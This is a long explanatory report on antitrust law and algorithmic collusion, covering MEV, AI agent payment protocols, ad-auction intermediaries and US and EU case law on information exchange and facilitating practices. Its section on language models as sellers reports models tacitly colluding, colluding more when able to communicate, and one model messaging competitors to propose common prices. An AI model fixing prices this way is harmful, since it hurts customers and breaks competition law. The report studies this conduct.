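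These payments resemble the payment policies in the theory in that programs make them automatically and they depend on an outcome. But a searcher pays a proposer for something it needs, and pays so much because other searchers are bidding for the same thing.

A payment not to bid would go to one of those other searchers. Suppose two bots find the same $18 opportunity, and one pays the other $2 to stay out. The first bot can win with a tiny bid and keep almost $16. The proposer loses what the two bots gain, just as the auctioneer does when bidders' agents pay each other. ESMA does not describe any such payments.

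### What the regulators have decided

ESMA accepts that some MEV is useful. Bots that buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive bring the two prices together. But most MEV profits come from ordinary users, who often do not know they are paying. ESMA suggests identifying the harmful kinds by looking for participants with better information or more power than the users whose transactions they handle. The EU's main crypto law does not mention MEV, though it requires firms to report reasonable suspicions about orders and how the ledger is working.

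In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began with research. *Review of Maximal Extractable Value & Blockchain Oracles* (Humphry, Avramovic and colleagues, 2024) drew on 22 interviews with industry experts. Most of them thought maximal extractable value (MEV) had both good and bad effects, and most disapproved of sandwich attacks. One interviewee, the co-founder of a blockchain company, argued that the attackers were doing nothing illegal and were just exploring the options the design left open.

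During the FCA's consultation, some firms asked it to put MEV on a list of legitimate market practices, which are exempt from the ban on market abuse. The FCA refused in its final rules of June 2026 because an exemption might normalize harmful conduct. Whether a particular use of MEV is abusive "depends on the facts". The FCA says the rules come into force on 25 October 2027.

These rules cover market abuse, meaning insider dealing and market manipulation, so they do not depend on whether two firms agreed to anything. The FCA counts fixing prices at an "abnormal or artificial level" as manipulation. If one bot paid another to stop bidding for a crypto token and the price fell as a result, the regulator might have a case without proving an agreement. But the rules do not apply to markets such as petrol, hotel rooms or advertising slots.

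### Agents with wallets

Developers increasingly put stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar, into agents' wallets for the agents to spend as they work. An agent might buy fresh data, query a more capable model or pay for a security check on code. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that nobody has to approve the individual purchases.

The most widely used system is x402, which the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after 402, the web's old code for "payment required". An agent asks a website for some data, and the site replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the site checks the payment and sends the data. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that took over the protocol in July, wants agents to handle money "as easily as they exchange data".

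Three other protocols do related jobs:

- AP2, from Google, lets a merchant verify that a user authorized an agent's purchase. The user signs a "mandate", which CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes as an instruction defining what the agent may do, under what conditions and within what limits.
- ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy from merchants inside a conversation with an AI assistant.
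- MPP, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handles payments between machines. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* explains that an agent can authorize a spending limit once and then make a stream of tiny payments, without recording each one on a blockchain.

MPP's streams would best suit the payments in the theory. An advertising slot may be worth half a cent to the weaker of two bidders, and the best payment in a first-price auction would then be a quarter of a cent. A separate blockchain transaction for each payment could easily cost more than the payment. In *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, Allen, Whiteside and colleagues also propose a way to defer payments under x402.

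Agents and other software now make a great many of these payments, but most are small. Grigera Naón cites figures from Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped create. The cumulative number of payments rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later, and more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

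Other counts differ. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) found 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains, worth about $52.7 million in total, or an average of 26 cents each. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives adjusted figures of about $15 million across 109.6 million transactions.

Even these totals overstate how much agents are buying. Hodge concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. According to CryptoSlate, adjusted volume fell 77% from a peak of $5.15 million in November 2025, although the number of payments had recovered somewhat by May 2026. Kolumbus and colleagues cite an estimate that online advertising auctions, where payments between bidders could do the most damage, are an industry worth more than 1% of US GDP.

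### Could a rival be the payee?

The published descriptions of these protocols include nothing that would stop an agent from paying a competitor. Their safeguards protect the payer. A mandate shows that the user authorized the spending, and a limit caps the loss if the agent makes a mistake. Neither involves checking whether the recipient sells the same product as the payer. If a petrol station's owner authorizes an agent to pay the station across the road up to $50 a day, payments up to that amount are within the mandate.

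The protocols would not be enough on their own, however. Under x402, the recipient quotes a price for something and the payer accepts it. If a firm wanted to pay a rival according to a policy, its own software would have to check what the rival did and calculate the amount. Two firms could also disguise the payment as a purchase. One agent might sell a "market report" for $2.10 a day, and the other might buy it only on days when the seller's product prices were high.

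Payments on a blockchain leave evidence, since anyone can look up the amount and time of a transfer and the two wallets involved. An investigator could compare these transfers with the firms' prices. But the ledger shows wallet addresses, not names, which ESMA cites as one reason sandwich attacks are hard to trace when the attacker uses several wallets. Payments in an MPP session would leave even less evidence, because the individual payments never reach the blockchain.

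### Who places the bids in online advertising

Advertisers usually set a budget, a goal and perhaps a maximum price, and software chooses their bids. Kolumbus and colleagues note that this software comes either from the platform that runs the auction or from a third party.

Whether a platform or an outside agency does the bidding matters for collusion. A platform that bids for two competing advertisers has little reason to help them pay each other, because their savings would come out of its own revenue. An outside agency works for the advertisers, and if it represents both, it can lower their bids without any payment between them.

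Suppose two advertisers value a slot at $1.00 and $0.50, an outsider values it at $0.40, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. If everyone bids separately, the first advertiser wins and pays $0.50. If the same agency bids for the first two, it can bid $1.00 for the first and nothing for the second, so the first still wins but pays $0.40. The second advertiser gives up nothing, since it would have lost anyway, and it may never learn that the agency didn't bid for it.

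In *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020) showed theoretically that a shared agency can reduce both the platform's revenue and the chance that slots go to the advertisers who value them most. The damage was greater in the format that search engines used than in the one Facebook used.

In *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (2021), Decarolis and Rovigatti studied nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions at a time when advertisers were increasingly bidding through a few large intermediaries. When these intermediaries merged, competing advertisers ended up sharing the same one. They estimate that the average resulting rise in concentration cut Google's revenue by about 11%.

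That figure does not measure collusion alone, because a larger intermediary also has more data and better software, and could save its clients money by bidding more skillfully. Still, it is the best available evidence that delegation to a common bidder can lower prices in a large commercial auction. It also suggests that payments between agents may be unnecessary in some markets, because rivals who share an agency can get much the same result without them.

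### Language models as sellers

Researchers have also tested whether language models collude when they set prices. The results depend partly on whether the models can do anything besides choose a price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4, a model from 2023, run competing firms in a simulated market for 300 rounds. In each round, each model received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes, then set a new price. The models could interact only through their prices, since they could not send messages or money. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

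Prices still settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. The models charged less when the instructions included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more units. Their written reasoning showed that they held back from price cuts partly to avoid a price war. This is the same kind of tacit collusion that the two petrol station owners practiced, and the researchers found similar behavior in auctions.

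In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), models acted as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to one another. Their tendency to collude also varied by model and with outside pressure, such as oversight or urgent demands from a superior.

Models sometimes propose a cartel without being told to. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machines, described one case in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The company instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model wrote to its competitors to suggest common prices, and they raised theirs. If people had sent those messages, a prosecutor would have direct evidence of price fixing, which most such cases lack.

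Experiments with side payments are much rarer. No published experiment appears to have put language models in charge of competing firms and let them decide whether to pay one another to charge higher prices. The closest is *CoopEval*'s test of payment contracts, but its language models played short, abstract games. In the simulated auctions that tested the payment theory, the agents were simple learning algorithms and the researchers chose the payment rule.

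Such an experiment would also test a proposed safeguard. Some theorists have looked for types of learning algorithm that will not collude, which might let a regulator approve an agent by checking how it learns. Kolumbus and colleagues point out that these guarantees do not carry over once agents can pay each other, because the payments change the payoffs from which the agents learn. An agent that prices competitively in every test could still learn to charge more once a rival pays it to do so.

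## Information exchange between rivals

A firm that receives money under a rival's payment policy may also learn about the rival. If the rival's agent pays $2.10 on every day when the price is high, anyone who looks at the records can work out what the rival wants. American courts have spent a century deciding when competitors may share information about their business.

Plaintiffs use information exchange in two ways. They may offer it as evidence that the firms fixed prices, and if they prove the price fixing, the per se rule applies. They may also challenge the exchange itself. In that case they do not have to prove that the firms agreed on a price, but they must prove that the firms agreed to share information and show under the rule of reason that the sharing harms competition. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, drew this distinction in *Todd v. Exxon*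 (2001). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over frozen potatoes, relies on it.

### Six American cases

After the First World War, 365 hardwood producers joined an "Open Competition Plan". According to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the members made a third of the country's hardwood. They exchanged minute details of their stocks, production, shipments, prices and customers, along with their views on future market conditions. Their association's statistician circulated the reports and warned members against producing too much. The Court held the plan unlawful, although the government had not proved a specific agreement on prices. Justices Holmes and Brandeis dissented. Brandeis wrote, in a passage quoted in *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange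 of Price Information Among Competitors*, that the Sherman Act "certainly does not command that competition shall be pursued blindly".

In *American Linseed* (1923), a dozen makers of linseed oil bought a similar service from an outside bureau. Each had to send in its price list, report any departure from it at once, and put down a deposit it would lose if it broke the rules. The Supreme Court condemned this arrangement too. The firms had "intimate knowledge" of one another's business, while their customers were scattered and unorganized and did not know what the sellers knew. The Court asked whether the arrangement's "tendency is to suppress competition", a test the Justice Department still uses.

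In 1925 the Supreme Court ruled for industry associations in two cases on information exchange. In *Maple Flooring*, 22 manufacturers shared their average costs, freight rates, and figures on past sales and stocks. The reports did not identify customers or, by the time of the trial, individual sellers, and the association published much of the material. The government could not show that members had used their meetings to settle future prices. The Court reasoned that some exchanges serve the public because they "avoid the waste which inevitably attends the unintelligent conduct of economic enterprise". The U.S. Department of Justice (2010) quoted this line in a paper accepting that information sharing can help competition. In the second case, decided the same day, Justice Stone wrote for the Court and refused to infer from cement makers' exchanges that they meant to control prices.

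The cardboard box makers in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Container Corp* (1969) had a much looser arrangement. Eighteen firms accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States. When one asked a rival what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the rival usually answered. Prices were falling, a new plant cost only $50,000 to $75,000, and the number of manufacturers had grown from 30 to 51. The government still won. The Court explained that a firm that knew a competitor's price usually matched it, so the exchange stabilized prices "though at a downward level".

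The majority's language in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* was sweeping, so Justice Fortas wrote separately to say that he did not read the opinion as making such exchanges of information illegal per se. He thought the government still had to prove an unreasonable restraint of trade, and that it had done so. In *United States v. Container Corp. of America, et al* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina then barred the firms from exchanging information on specific sales to identified customers for the purpose, or with the effect, of stabilizing prices.

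In *Gypsum* (1978), wallboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices that customers said they had been offered. The firms argued that they needed to check because a law against price discrimination let them cut one customer's price to meet a rival's offer. A jury convicted them of price fixing. The convictions did not stand, because the trial judge had told the jurors that an effect on prices was enough, whatever the firms intended, and the Supreme Court held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. In a footnote, the Court confirmed Fortas's reading of *Container* and told judges to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. It added that exchanges of current prices have the greatest potential to do harm.

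*Todd v. Exxon* concerned buyers of labor. An employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had held down the salaries of managers and technical staff by sharing pay data through a consulting firm. A trial judge dismissed her complaint, but the Second Circuit revived it in an opinion by then-Judge Sonia Sotomayor. The consultants combined the companies' figures before sending them out, but a company could get regularly updated figures for as few as three competitors, and so could learn a good deal about its rivals' pay budgets.

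| Case | Age of the data | Individual firms identifiable? | Open to customers or workers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Column* (1921) | Current, with forecasts | Yes | No | Unlawful |
| *American Linseed* (1923) | Current | Yes | No | Unlawful |
| *Maple Flooring* (1925) | Past | No | Largely | Lawful |
| *Container* (1969) | Latest price or quote | Yes | No | Unlawful |
| *Gypsum* (1978) | Current | Yes | No | Convictions overturned over intent |
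| *Todd* (2001) | Current and planned | Partly | No | Complaint could proceed |

### What makes an exchange harmful

Old data is usually safer to exchange because a firm cannot use last year's price to catch a rival that is undercutting it today. How quickly data becomes outdated depends on the market. A month-old price is useless to a petrol station but may still be accurate for a supplier with annual contracts.

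Combining data also makes an exchange less risky, provided that nobody can work out the individual figures. Suppose a report gives the average salary of engineers at three companies as $100,000. A company that pays $94,000 can work out that the other two pay $103,000 on average. With thirty companies in the report, the same calculation would show almost nothing about any one of them. Even industry totals can support collusion, though. The OECD cites a model by Awaya and Krishna in which firms that can secretly cut prices sustain almost perfect collusion by sharing only their total sales, from which they can infer whether somebody cheated.

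Publishing information lets customers use it to find a better price. This was one of the main differences between the flooring makers and the linseed oil makers. But rivals can use published information too, and official advice conflicts on how much an exchange matters when prices are already easy to see. The OECD's economists consider exchanges riskier in opaque markets, where they add the most new information. The European Union told the OECD that the more transparent a market already is, the more likely it is that reducing uncertainty further will cause concern. Both can be right, because the first report on an opaque market may reveal a great deal, while in a transparent market one more detail may be all firms need to detect cheating.

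Market structure matters for the same reasons as in tacit collusion. An exchange is more dangerous when there are few sellers, similar products, steady demand and high barriers to entry. *Container* shows that an exchange can be dangerous without all of these features, since new firms could enter the box industry cheaply and many did. The U.S. Supreme Court gave more weight to the fact that relatively few sellers dominated the industry and competed on price to sell interchangeable boxes.

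### Why reciprocity counted as concerted action

The box makers had no written plan, association or price schedule. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the case was unlike any earlier price case, but it still found the joint conduct that Section 1 requires, because each firm gave rivals its prices expecting to get theirs when it asked.

Telling a rival your latest quote is normally a bad idea, since the rival can then match or undercut it. A box maker that answered a rival's request for its latest quote got nothing from the customer for doing so, but answering made sense if the rival would share its own quotes in return. A petrol station's owner doesn't need her rivals to reciprocate, because she posts her prices to attract drivers and would do so even if the station across the road had no sign.

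Because the defendants in *Container* agreed to share prices but not to fix them, the government also had to show how the sharing affected competition.

The U.S. Department of Justice applied this reasoning in its February 2026 brief in the frozen potato case. According to the buyers who sued, four producers with 97% to 98% of the market sent weekly sales data to a service called PotatoTrack, and each got back reports that showed its own figures beside those of the other three. The producers argued that sharing data in the expectation of getting data back is not an agreement. The department replied that *Container* had settled the point, and that passing the data through a third party makes no difference. It also cited older rulings that a firm acts jointly with rivals if it knowingly accepts an invitation to join a common plan.

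The brief is an argument by the government, not a ruling. It took no position on whether the buyers' case should go ahead.

### The European rule

In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), Dutch mobile phone operators met once and discussed cutting the commissions they paid to dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, which EU law forbids even without an agreement. It also presumed that a firm that receives a competitor's information and stays in the market will use it.

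Even if only one firm discloses information, the presumption applies to a recipient that stays silent and carries on trading. According to the European Union's note to the OECD, the recipient can avoid the presumption by publicly distancing itself, for example by telling the others that it does not want such information, or by reporting the exchange to the authorities. American law has no such presumption, so a plaintiff there would have to persuade a court that the recipient had joined in.

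The Court of Justice went further in *Banco BPN* (2024), holding that an exchange of confidential, strategic information can be a restriction "by object", which means that a competition authority need not prove any effect on the market. The authority must still examine the content of the exchange and the market around it. Portugal's competition authority had fined 14 banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information on loans over many years, including the margins they planned to charge over a benchmark interest rate. It did not allege that they had agreed on those margins. Under American law, a plaintiff who challenged the same exchange without alleging price fixing would have to satisfy the rule of reason.

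European authorities have had mixed results when they have had to prove effects. Norway's authority fined three grocery chains 4.9 billion kroner over an arrangement that let their "price hunters" collect one another's shelf prices several times a day. The prices were public, but according to the OECD, the authority found that a chain had less reason to cut a price when its rivals could match the cut within hours. An appeals tribunal upheld the decision. In Spain, a court threw out a case against cigarette makers that had received one another's daily sales data through a wholesaler. The authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the data, and some of the supposed effects had continued after access to it ended.

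### What happened to prices

In 1993, Denmark's competition authority tried to help buyers of ready-mixed concrete by publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged in three regions. Within a year, the average prices of the reported grades rose 15% to 20%. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, whose 1997 study the OECD summarizes, concluded that publication had probably weakened competition. Before the prices were published, a firm could give one builder a secret discount without starting a price war. Denmark later dropped the policy.

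From 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website. Fernando Luco found in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (2019) that margins rose by roughly 10% on average. They rose most where drivers rarely compared prices, and fell where drivers compared them often. Published prices help both buyers and sellers, so their effect on margins depends partly on which side uses them more.

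Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied Australian petrol chains that used a platform to see one another's prices at high frequency. When one chain lost access, the OECD reports, competition softened and margins rose, the opposite of what would be expected if sharing simply raised prices. The chain could no longer respond quickly to its rivals' prices, which in effect committed it to charging more. An authority that cuts off one firm and leaves the rest connected may therefore weaken competition further.

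None of these studies measures a payment between rivals, but they show that changing what competitors can see of one another's prices can cost customers a substantial amount, even without a cartel. They also show that it is hard to predict from the design of an exchange whether it will raise or lower prices.

### American policy since 2023

For years, American firms could rely on safe harbors, official descriptions of exchanges that the government would normally not challenge. The best known, from a 1996 policy on health care, treated data at least three months old as unlikely to cause concern. The Justice Department withdrew that policy in February 2023. The EU's 2023 guidelines likewise abandoned an older presumption that individual firms' data counted as historic after a year.

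Later in 2023 the department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from meat processors and sent them reports comparing their performance. The government alleged that these exchanges unreasonably restrained trade in chicken, pork and turkey, according to the Federal Register notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). The government did not need to prove a price-fixing agreement. In February 2026 a judge refused to end the case before trial, and in May the two sides filed a proposed settlement.

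The settlement, which needed a court's approval, would restrict what Agri Stats may report but let it stay in business. According to the OECD, the company would stop providing sales reports and pricing data. It could no longer report an individual company's or plant's confidential production costs, or include rankings and other markers that help processors recognize one another. It would have to make most of its remaining information available on reasonable terms to anyone in the United States, including meat buyers. The settlement would also limit how recent the information could be.

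Judges have ruled both ways in private lawsuits over Agri Stats's reports. In 2023, a federal judge in Chicago rejected an information-exchange claim against chicken processors. The evidence showed that any harm came from processors passing whole reports to one another, not from what Agri Stats sent to each of them. In 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to exempt combined data in a similar pork case, and wrote that sharing such data can violate the law even if nobody can link it to a particular competitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), filed in March in a turkey case, sides with the Minnesota judge. It argues that courts should not presume an exchange lawful, and that plaintiffs may prove harm indirectly by showing that the firms have market power and that the exchange is likely to hurt competition.

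Business at OECD, which represents employers and industry, complained to the OECD in June 2026 that the loss of the safe harbors had been deliberate and had left firms to make complex judgments without a clear framework. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, withdrew their guidelines on collaborations between competitors in December 2024. On February 23, 2026, they asked for public comments to help them write new guidance. Business at OECD expected new guidance to follow, and it could be the natural place for the agencies to address payments between agents.

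### What a rival learns from a payment

What a payment reveals depends on what triggers it. In the example with two sellers, the first pays the second $2.10 whenever the second charges a high price. The payment shows the second seller that the first wants it to charge a high price and will pay for that. This is private information about a particular firm's wishes, and if the payments continue, it also indicates what that firm will reward in the future. The payment doesn't reveal the first seller's price or costs, because it is triggered by the second seller's price, which the second seller already knows.

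The payments in the second-price auction reveal more. The small payment of 0.01 arrives only when the stronger bidder's agent has bid exactly 1, so a rival that receives it knows that bid even if the auctioneer keeps bids secret. This is very close to *Container*, since the rival learns an identified competitor's latest bid for a specific item. A court could treat the payment as it would an ordinary message.

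In the first-price auction, the sensitive information goes from the recipient of the payment to the payer. The stronger bidder pays 0.25 whenever the weaker one bids zero. Under Kolumbus and colleagues' formulas, the best payment is half the weaker bidder's value regardless of the stronger bidder's value, so the recipient cannot infer the payer's value from the amount. But the payer has to know when its rival has bid zero. If the auctioneer does not disclose losing bids, the simplest solution is for the rival's agent to report its own bids to collect the payment. It would then be giving a competitor current, confidential, firm-specific data, round after round. *Container* and *Gypsum* apply to those reports whether or not the payment itself counts as information.

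Concerted action is harder to infer from reciprocity when the conduct is a payment between agents. A box maker had little reason to reveal its prices unless it expected its rivals to reveal theirs. A firm that pays a rival's agent may gain even if the rival never pays it, as the first seller in the example did when it alone paid. The payer expects a higher price in return, but it can get that from the way the rival's software learns. The Justice Department refers in its brief to a "mutual expectation", and if nobody at the second firm has noticed the payments, only the payer expects anything.

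A report of a losing bid fits the *Container* reasoning better. Bidders do not normally volunteer such reports to competitors, and a firm that sets up its agent to send them for money presumably expects to be paid. Each side then knowingly gives the other something that makes sense only as part of an exchange.

Plaintiffs have an easier task under European law because it does not require reciprocity. The European Union's note to the OECD explains that Article 101 forbids contact between competitors that serves "to influence the conduct on the market" of a rival or to reveal a firm's own plans, if the contact aims at or leads to abnormal conditions of competition. Paying a rival to charge more is plainly an attempt to influence its conduct. A firm that notices the money, keeps it and goes on trading looks much like one that receives a competitor's price plans and says nothing. The paid firm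 could distance itself by returning the money.

But the firm has to be aware of the payments. The OECD points to *Eturas* (2016), which concerned an online booking system that capped travel agents' discounts. The Court of Justice refused to presume that the agents had colluded merely because the system contained the cap; they had to have been aware of it. A simple learning agent may receive only a total for each round, with no way to tell how much of it came from a competitor. The payments would presumably appear in the firm's accounts, but the fact that an employee could find them there does not mean that the firm knows about them.

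A deeper objection, which applies even if everyone knows about the payments, is that information changes what a firm believes, whereas a payment changes what it earns. The box makers' telephone calls helped them predict what their rivals would do but did not change the profit they would earn from any given price. When both sellers in the example pay each other, a high price earns each of them more than a low one, whatever the other charges, so the payments would raise prices even if the sellers remained completely uncertain about each other.

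A court that treated the payments only as an exchange of information could order full disclosure and leave the harm in place. Disclosure is part of the remedy in the Agri Stats settlement, which removes the most sensitive data and opens most of the rest to buyers. If the two sellers similarly published their payment policies, with every amount, on a website that any customer could read, customers would know why prices were high, but each agent would still earn more by charging the high price.

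The precedents on information exchange apply most clearly to sealed auctions, where the agents have to disclose private bids to make the payments work, or disclose them by paying. They are much less useful against two petrol stations whose prices are public. In the United States, a plaintiff suing the stations would have to challenge the incentive that the payments create.

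## Facilitating practices

A facilitating practice is conduct that helps rivals coordinate even if they have not agreed to. The best-known example is sharing information. Other facilitating practices change how much a firm earns by cutting its price, as do payments between agents. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, a case about software, the Third Circuit noted researchers' warnings that pricing algorithms can "facilitate" anticompetitive behavior.

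*Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination* (Salop 1982, final version 1986) is the standard economic account of facilitating practices. Salop distinguishes information exchange, which helps firms notice a price cut sooner, from what he calls incentive management, which changes the firms' profits. He had worked on the Federal Trade Commission's case against the makers of a gasoline additive, and he named the two firms in his examples Ethyl and DuPont after the biggest defendants.

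### Penalties that firms impose on themselves

Suppose two firms each choose a high or a low price. The table shows one firm's profit, using Salop's numbers. The other firm faces the same payoffs.

| | Both high | Only this firm low | Only the rival low | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100 | 140 | −10 | 70 |
| Penalty of 50 for a low price the rival doesn't match | 100 | 90 | −10 | 70 |

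Suppose two firms each make 100 at the high price, and a firm that cuts its price makes 140 until its rival notices and follows. If the rival takes long enough, the cut is worth making. But if each firm signs a contract with an outsider, promising to pay 50 whenever it charges the low price and its rival does not, a cut earns only 90. Neither firm then cuts its price, so neither ever pays the 50.

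The penalty also helps prices rise. When both firms charge the low price, the first to raise its price sees its profit fall from 70 to −10. Without the penalty, its rival makes 140 in the meantime, so it has an incentive to delay. With the penalty, the rival makes 90 by waiting and 100 by following, so it follows at once. Because the first firm can foresee this, it is willing to raise its price first.

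Few firms would sign such a blatant contract, but Salop shows that ordinary sales terms can have the same effect. One is a promise to refund past customers if the price later falls, a type of most-favored-nation clause. Suppose a company has sold ten power-station generators for $10 million each and not yet delivered them. It could win an eleventh order by cutting its price to $9 million, but it would then owe the earlier buyers $1 million each, or $10 million in total, which is more than the new order brings in. The Justice Department alleged in the 1970s that General Electric and Westinghouse used such clauses to coordinate their generator prices.

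When a seller promises to match rivals' prices, the rivals gain little by cutting theirs. If one petrol station promises to match any price across the road, the station opposite wins no customers by charging less. The station that made the promise can also raise its price first without losing customers, because drivers who see a lower price opposite can ask for it. In industrial contracts, a weaker version lets the seller either match a lower offer or release the customer. This clause works mainly by spreading information, because the customer has to reveal the rival's offer to use it.

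Customers accept these terms because each values its own protection, while the harm falls mostly on other customers, who face a seller less willing to give discounts. Salop calls this a free-rider effect in reverse. *Developing Administrable MFN Enforcement Policy* (Salop, 2012), a set of slides for a government workshop, lists both the clauses' possible efficiencies, such as protecting buyers from opportunism, and the ways they may harm competition.

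A firm can gain from promising refunds even if its rival makes no such promise. Salop credits this result to the economist Cooper. In Salop's example, which adds a middle price, the promise raises the firm's profit from 70 to 80. Its rival's profit rises from 70 to 130, because the rival can charge slightly less without starting a price war. The payment in the first-price auction also benefited the rival more than the bidder that set it up.

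### What could a court order the firms to do?

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defense of tolerating tacit collusion in a 1962 article. He argued that a seller with few rivals behaves like any other rational seller by considering everything that will affect its profits, including how its rivals will react. In his view, a court that ordered it to ignore those reactions would be requiring it to behave irrationally.

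In the petrol example, such an order would require each owner to ignore the fact that the other can read her sign. If a judge instead ordered them to charge $3.10, he would have to revise that price whenever the wholesale price changed, and would end up regulating petrol prices. Turner thought that if concentrated industries were a problem, the government should break up the firms.

Richard Posner, then a law professor, replied in 1969 that high prices in such markets are not automatic. When one firm raises its price, a rival can profit for a time by keeping its own price low. A rival that matches the increase has therefore chosen to cooperate, much as if it had accepted an offer. Posner concluded that courts could punish tacit collusion as they punish a cartel, and that firms facing damages would compete.

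Salop's table supports Posner on the facts, since the firm that delays makes 140. Salop also credits Posner with observing that the more easily firms can restore a high price after a price war, the more tempting it is to cheat, because the cheater loses less.

But Turner's view of the remedy prevailed, and Posner himself eventually seemed to accept much of it. As a federal appeals judge, he ruled for the phone companies in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015). He asked how a seller in a concentrated market should choose a price if tacit collusion were illegal, and whether it would have to prove that its price only just covered its costs.

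Turner's objection doesn't apply to a practice that a firm can give up. A court can order a manufacturer to drop its refund clause without anyone having to calculate the right price, and the manufacturer can still watch its rivals and respond to them as it likes. But the court still needs a reason to ban the practice, and firms need to know beforehand which practices are unlawful.

### Sugar prices and air fares

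The leading early case concerned the Sugar Institute, formed in 1927 by fifteen refiners that supplied most of the country's sugar. Refiners customarily announced price changes in advance, but they had been giving secret discounts to favored customers. Under the Institute's code of ethics, each member promised to sell only on the terms it had announced, though no member promised to charge a particular price.

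In *Sugar Institute v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court condemned the scheme but let the announcements continue. It reasoned that the harm came from the steps the refiners took to ensure nobody departed from an announced price. A refiner free to give secret discounts could undercut its rivals before they noticed. The promise to keep to announced prices removed that opportunity, much as Salop's penalty does.

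The refiners had signed a common code, so the government easily proved an agreement. The case shows that rivals may not agree to adopt a practice that weakens price competition, even if they never agree on a price. It doesn't show whether each firm may adopt the practice independently.

In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, a clearinghouse that sent each airline's fares to the other airlines and to travel agents' computers. A fare could carry a future date on which sales would begin, so an airline could post an increase that would start in two weeks, wait to see whether its rivals posted the same one, and withdraw or postpone it if they didn't. It lost no passengers in the meantime because it was not yet selling tickets at the higher fare.

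The airlines could also attach codes to their fares. Suppose one airline offered a discount on its rival's most profitable route, and the rival did the same in return. An airline could put the same code on both discounts to signal that it would end one if its rival ended the other. The department regarded this as bargaining by computer.

The airlines settled without admitting that they had broken the law. With some exceptions, the 1994 final decree barred them from posting fares that were not yet for sale and from using codes to link fares on different routes. Turner's objection does not rule out this kind of order, because the airlines could obey it and still match one another's fares.

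But the order may not have achieved much. The economist Amalia Miller found in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (2010) that fares fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the airlines' signals amounted to an agreement.

### The Ethyl case

Section 5 of the *Federal Trade Commission Act* prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not require an agreement. Congress left the phrase undefined in 1914 because it expected businesses to keep inventing new practices. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Texaco, Inc.* (1968) that Congress wanted the FTC to stop harmful practices "in their incipiency", before they had done all their damage. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, and the FTC's usual remedy is an order to stop the practice.

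The FTC tested the limits of this power in the case Salop had worked on. Refiners added lead compounds to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. In 1974 four companies made all the compounds sold in the United States. Du Pont and Ethyl together had about 72% of the market, and PPG and Nalco shared the rest. The market was well suited to tacit collusion because the compounds were nearly identical and refiners bought about the same amount at any plausible price. Demand was also collapsing because new cars needed unleaded gasoline, so no newcomer would build a plant.

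In 1979 the FTC challenged several practices. Three of them mattered in the end:

- All four companies quoted a delivered price that included transport, which made their prices easier to compare.
- Du Pont and Ethyl promised customers that nobody else would get a lower price.
- The same two companies announced price increases a few days earlier than the 30 days' notice their contracts required.

The FTC did not allege that the companies had agreed to any of this, and it conceded that each practice had a legitimate business purpose. In its own ruling, the FTC (1983) rejected the companies' argument that Section 5 required an agreement. It thought individual practices could be unlawful if the market was prone to coordination, prices had been uncompetitive, and no benefit to competition made up for the harm. It ordered Ethyl and Du Pont to give up the price promises and the extra notice, and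 to let customers buy without transport included.

The Second Circuit threw out the FTC's order in *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), usually known as the *Ethyl* case. It held that without at least a tacit agreement, the FTC must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or "the absence of an independent legitimate business reason".

The companies' practices passed this test easily because of their long histories. Ethyl had introduced its price promise more than fifty years before the case, to assure small refiners that large ones such as Standard Oil would not get a better deal. It began quoting delivered prices in 1937 because customers asked for them. Ethyl was the only producer until 1948, so it could not have adopted either practice to coordinate with competitors. Du Pont made the same promise for the same reason when it entered the market.

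The judges also worried about fair warning, because a company could hardly have worked out in advance what was illegal. The FTC allowed 30 days' notice of a price increase but not a few days more, and it condemned certain practices at Ethyl and Du Pont but not at their smaller rivals.

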